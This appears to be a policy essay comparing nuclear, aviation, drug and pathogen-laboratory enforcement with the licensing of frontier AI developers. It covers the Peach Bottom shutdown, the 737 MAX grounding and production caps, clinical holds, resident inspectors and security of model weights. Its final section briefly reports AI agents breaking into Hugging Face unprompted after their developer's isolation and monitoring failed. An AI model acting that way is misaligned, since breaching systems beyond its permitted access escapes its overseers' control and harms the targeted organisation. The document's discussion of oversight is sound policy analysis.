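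A shutdown order can deter a reactor's owner when a $17,000 fine would not. On March 24, 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a tip that control room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency found that this had gone on for at least five months and that managers knew or should have known. One week after the tip, it ordered the plant to shut down its only running reactor within 36 hours.

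The plant stayed closed for two years. The shutdown cost the operating company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The company retrained its control room staff and replaced their high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones. The NRC also proposed fining 33 operators $500 to $1,000 each, its first fines against individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*.

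Milder penalties had failed. Between 1970 and 1987, the plant received eight notices of violation and its operator paid $485,000 in fines, according to *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*, a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The shutdown cost about 500 times as much as those fines. The GAO also found that the NRC had no criteria for what a plant must do to reopen.

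Critics think the NRC later became more lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* contrasts the 1987 shutdown of Peach Bottom with the agency's mild response when people slept on duty there again in 2007. The 2007 sleepers were security guards rather than reactor operators, which may explain part of the difference.

### Grounding and limiting Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each aircraft design and the factory that builds it. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the model could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019. China grounded the model the next day, and the FAA followed on March 13, after most other major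 regulators. The US grounding lasted 20 months.

The FAA acted much faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. It grounded 171 similar planes the next day, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). Later that month the FAA (2024) refused to let Boeing expand MAX production, which left the company limited to 38 planes a month. In October 2025 the agency raised the limit to 42 after its inspectors reviewed the production lines, Fortune (2025) reported. In May 2026 it supported an increase to 47, according to AviationPros.

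A production limit is a useful penalty because it doesn't take away anything customers already have. Airlines kept flying their existing planes once the planes had passed inspection, and Boeing could earn a higher limit by improving its factories. But Boeing's output in 2024 fell well below the limit, so the extra inspections probably mattered more than the limit at first. An AI regulator could cap the computing power a developer uses for training, or the number of customers for a new model, and raise the cap as the developer fixed its faults.

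The FAA also lets manufacturers' employees do some of its work, and can withdraw that authority. It stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX planes in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the agency returned the authority for all planes of both models only in July 2026. This matters for proposals that rely on private auditors, because a government can take work back from them only if it has enough staff to do the work itself.

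### Stopping a drug trial before it starts

A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and waits 30 days. The trial can then go ahead unless the agency objects. If the agency thinks the volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, it imposes a clinical hold, and the trial can't begin until the company resolves the problem. The company therefore doesn't need the FDA's express approval to start the trial, but it does need it to sell the drug later. The FDA can also put a hold on a trial already in progress, or on only part of it.

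The FDA puts applications on hold much more often than the Select Agent Program or the NRC withdraws a license. Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser, who both worked at the agency, found that it put on hold about 9% of the applications its main drug center received in 2013. Many of the affected companies later satisfied the agency and started their trials.

A hold is easier to impose because nobody depends on the product yet, as with a ban on an unreleased AI model. The company can also often get the hold lifted by supplying better data or changing the dose.

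### Responsive regulation

Ian Ayres, a legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, explained in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) why a regulator might rarely use its strongest powers and still be effective. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. At the wide base, officials persuade. If that fails, they send a warning letter, then impose a civil penalty, then seek a criminal one. Next they suspend the license, and at the top they revoke it. When the company starts to cooperate, officials move back down.

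Starting with persuasion takes few resources, and it suits the many companies that broke a rule by mistake or through poor management. A regulator that punishes them immediately gives them a reason to hide information and fight every order in court. But a company that wants to cheat will exploit a regulator that only persuades. Such a company takes a warning seriously if it believes that a fine will follow, and a fine seriously if it believes that it could lose its license. Ayres and Braithwaite also thought the intermediate steps were necessary, because revocation is too drastic for most violations, and companies won't expect officials to use it if it is the only penalty.

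The NRC's 56 notices, 12 fines and very few stronger measures fit this pattern well, as does the Select Agent Program's offer of a voluntary plan backed by the threat of suspension. Peach Bottom fits it less well. The NRC could have closed the plant at any time during the 17 years in which it sent notices and collected small fines, yet the operator didn't correct its problems. The threat seems to have become believable only when the agency carried it out. Regulators therefore have to use the severe sanction occasionally, and other licensees have to see them do it.

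American AI enforcement has small fines under SB 53 and a severe measure in the June 2026 export order against Anthropic, but little in between. A regulator that could limit a developer's growth, suspend one use of a model or delay the next release would have less need for trivial fines or full shutdowns.

### What the counts leave out

A regulator may revoke no licenses because its licensees are very safe or because it is afraid to act against them, and the number of revocations does not show which. Enforcement counts also depend on how closely inspectors look. In the NRC's northeastern region, minor findings rose from 2.7 per reactor in 2020 to 5.7 in 2024. The agency thinks this was probably because inspectors returned to the plants after the pandemic.

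Findings at US nuclear plants may now fall because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is inspecting less. In March 2026 it kept its two resident inspectors at each plant but cut routine inspection hours by an estimated 38% (NRC, 2026). It also changed how it assesses minor faults, so it will record fewer of them. The NRC explains in its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* that 25 years of data show better performance and that some inspections found very little. It rated 90 of 95 reactors in its top category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That record may well justify the cut, but a drop in findings next year won't show whether the cut was safe.

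Inspectors can also miss a serious fault for years. In 2015 a private laboratory found live anthrax in a sample that the US Army had supposedly killed. The Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, a registered facility, had mistakenly sent live spores to well over 100 laboratories over about a decade.

Some accidents happen outside the regulated group. Laboratories reported 273 releases of listed agents in 2024, 190 of them at unregistered laboratories. These are typically places such as hospital laboratories that handle a patient's sample before they know what is in it. Most of the 273 releases exposed workers, but nobody fell ill. An AI regulator would have the same gap in coverage for developers below its compute threshold.

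Accident rates and surprise inspections of randomly chosen licensees are better tests of a regulator than the number of penalties it imposes. Since the Select Agent Program began in 2003, no worker in a regulated laboratory has died from work with listed agents, and the program knows of no illness among the public from such work. This is good evidence that the system works reasonably well, although such deaths would probably be rare even with weaker rules.

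### What carries over to frontier AI

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses the FAA as a model for certification and the FDA as an example of how to regulate a product through several stages of development. It also borrows the NRC's requirement to build in protection against accidents, which for AI could mean keeping a model off outside networks and preventing anyone from copying its weights.

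| | Pathogen laboratories | Reactors | Airliners | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensees | 230 | 95 reactors | One large American manufacturer | About five leading developers |
| Can someone copy the hazard? | Yes, by growing it | No | Not easily | Yes, as a computer file |
| Pace | Up to five years to approve a laboratory | Years to approve a design | Almost a decade to approve the 737 MAX-7 | New models every few months |
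| Agreed safety tests | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accident record | Decades | Decades | About a century | A few years |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and this practice would be easy to apply to AI developers. Placing two inspectors at each of five developers would take only ten people, and they could see internal models that never reach the market. Inspectors who spend years at one company may come to sympathize with it, so the NRC moves them to another plant after at most seven years. Inspectors would also need employees to report problems. Peach Bottom had resident inspectors in 1987, but the NRC still learned from a tip that operators were sleeping on duty.

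The small number of developers has a disadvantage too. The Select Agent Program oversees 230 laboratories, so it can build a reputation for enforcement by suspending one every few years. A regulator with five licensees might never suspend anyone, and developers would have no way to judge whether it was willing to do so. Each decision would also affect a large part of the industry, so political pressure would be heavy.

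The pace of existing regulators would transfer less well to AI. In 2024 the NRC took an average of 101 days to process serious cases that did not involve its investigators and 229 days for those that did. A developer could complete a large training run in 100 days. The Select Agent Program approved one application in 2024 that it had received in 2019. The FAA (2026) approved the 737 MAX-7 in August after almost a decade of review. Mark and Scher warn that American administrative procedure may prove too slow for AI. They say that an AI approval scheme would need a flexibility that earlier ones lack, but no agency has yet shown that this can be done. Regulators have acted faster with emergency powers. The NRC closed Peach Bottom in a week, and the FAA grounded the 171 planes in a day.

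The pathogen program is the best guide to regulating a hazard that people can copy. It approves each person with access and requires permission for transfers and immediate reports of any loss. These rules would all make sense for model weights, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal a theft. AI inspectors would have to rely on records of who opened the weights and how much data left the facility.

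An AI model can also gain new abilities after approval when it is given better tools, unlike a reactor. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat their risk assessments after release if they learn something important about a model's capabilities or if new techniques improve it. An AI license would have to provide for these reviews, whereas aircraft certification mostly relies on each plane continuing to match the approved design.

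Regulators learned much of what they know about safety from disasters. Mark and Scher note that the United States created the FAA in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, and they fear that AI regulation could come too late if it waits for a similar disaster. Without a history of accidents, an AI regulator can't say how many a rule prevents. It can still require precautions that are useful without a precise estimate of the risk, such as secure storage for model weights and a tested way to shut a model down.

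### Whether the comparison misleads

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that a regulator can't certify a model as safe by testing it, because safety depends mostly on how people use the model. On this view, a model is more like a general tool than a reactor, whose dangers an engineer can study on site. A persuasive email may be marketing or the start of a fraud, and the model that writes it usually lacks the context to distinguish the two. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more of the effort into defenses outside the model, such as email filters.

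This is a strong objection to treating release approval like drug approval, because a drug trial measures effects on a defined group of patients at a defined dose, while no test of a general-purpose model can cover everything its users will try. The objection is much weaker against rules on security and containment. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no malicious user had asked them to. The faults were in how the company isolated and monitored its own models, which inspectors could have checked much as they check a pathogen laboratory.

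The comparison can also obscure the drawbacks of caution. The NRC approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. High costs and weak demand were partly responsible, but many in the industry also blame the regulator. Enforcement reports list violations, fines and suspensions, but not the safe reactors that nobody built. An AI regulator that copied only the NRC's strictness could delay useful models for years without any sign of a problem in its yearly figures.
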